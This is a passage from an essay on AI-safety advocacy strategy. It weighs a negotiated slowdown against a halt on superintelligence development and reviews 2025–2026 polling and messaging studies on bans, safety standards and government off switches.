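The main objection, raised in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that the plan holds back software while chips keep accumulating, so companies could race with far more compute if the deal collapsed. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, reaching about 10,000 times its level when the deal began to hold software back.

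Even Eli Lifland, one of the planners, estimates a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the risk continued at the same rate, the chance over ten years would be about 58 to 64 per cent.

Lifland thinks this favours a slowdown over a halt. If a deal fails after three years of slow progress, researchers will have had better AI to help them with alignment, whereas three years of a halt would have gained them mainly time. Supporters of a halt reply that a rule against training new AI is simple, while a slowdown requires officials to judge repeatedly whether the next system is safe. Lifland accepts that these repeated judgements make a disastrous mistake more likely under his plan. The choice depends partly on whether one worries more about the treaty failing or about officials misjudging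 a system.

Campaigners who soften their demand to win over people who doubt the danger itself give something up and gain very little. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection to the plan was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to sacrifice much to slow it down. The journalist Timothy Lee found the plan so implausible that he didn't know where to start.

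### What polls have found

The clearest comparison of a ban with a milder policy comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which does research and polling on AI policy, designed and ran the survey itself. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels to choose between pairs of policies.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
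|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

The ban on more powerful AI would have lasted until research proved such systems safe. Most voters preferred it to no regulation, but only a fifth preferred it to standards. The institute concludes that voters support a ban mostly because they don't want AI left unregulated.

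This conclusion is reasonable, but the standards in the question included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for superintelligence. A voter who believed the guardrails would work gave up very little safety by rejecting the ban. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That question offered no alternative, and the restriction it described would have let AI companies keep improving less capable systems.

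The AI Policy Institute says its questions named risks and costs, including bioweapons, loss of human control and slower innovation. It does not mention telling voters about inspections, limits on chips or what would happen to a country that refused to stop. Support for a ban could fall once people hear about enforcement, or rise if they learn that enforcement is possible.

The Future of Life Institute's own poll, published in October 2025, surveyed 2,000 American adults, according to PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*. The poll found that 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe and 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 per cent must therefore have supported both, even though a pause would stop the development that the other policy allows. Many people seem to want caution without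 having chosen a particular policy.

Americans doubt that they will get a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed, and half expected AI that matches human experts to come with minimal safeguards. On these figures, campaigners may need to spend less effort persuading Americans that a pause is desirable and more persuading them that campaigning for one can work.

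The ability to stop is popular too. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reported that 80 per cent of 1,690 American adults surveyed supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. The AI Policy Institute found 86 per cent support for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, but it did not tell respondents how the switch would work. Someone could agree while imagining only a way to unplug a machine, which is much less than the power to shut down a whole project.

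Bipartisan support may be harder to keep for international demands. A May poll of 1,002 registered voters for Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. The AI Policy Institute's poll found a much smaller gap, with 55 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans in favour of coordinating on AI standards, but that question was about allies. A deal with China could divide the parties more, whether it required a slowdown or a halt.

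Other researchers have compared reasons to worry rather than demands. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. American participants each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children performed most consistently, and those about extinction came last. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public about AI risk.

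This method only ranks messages against each other, so the one in last place might still move people to act. And in focus groups, people who worried about job loss, the winning theme, rarely thought of political action and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner who sincerely cares about jobs can start there and move on to superintelligence. Engagious found that this approach worked well for guardrails, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes people more willing to support a halt.

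### One voice or a whole field

The best message for one campaigner depends on what everyone else is saying. If twenty groups already ask for safety tests, another group asking for them will change little. A group that demands a halt instead tells officials that some experts think tests are not enough. That demand may also make the other twenty groups look more reasonable, although the radical flank studies give little sign that peaceful demands have this effect. If all twenty-one groups demand a halt, none will be left to help a senator write a law on testing, and opponents will be right when they say that AI safety means stopping AI.

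The opposite danger is that everyone softens their message. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 30 think a halt is necessary. If 20 of the 30 ask only for tests because they want to seem reasonable, an official will count ten supporters of a halt and decide that it is a fringe idea. The 20 may then feel they were right to keep quiet. Soares thinks something like this has happened in Washington, where the issue may seem more controversial than it is because there has been no proper national conversation about it.

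The official would be just as misled if the other 70 experts joined the demand for a halt because that demand attracted more attention. If all 100 say what they think, the official gets an accurate count. A bestselling book can still make 30 experts seem like 90, but critics such as MacAskill can correct this by publicizing their own case more, without the campaigners having to do less publicity.

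One group can also make both large and modest demands, if it believes in all of them. AI Futures Project followed Plan A in August with tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, so asking for a ten-year delay to superintelligence evidently hadn't made him unwelcome there. He told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, he thinks an American president will one day panic about AI, and he wants ideas like Plan A to be part of public debate by then.
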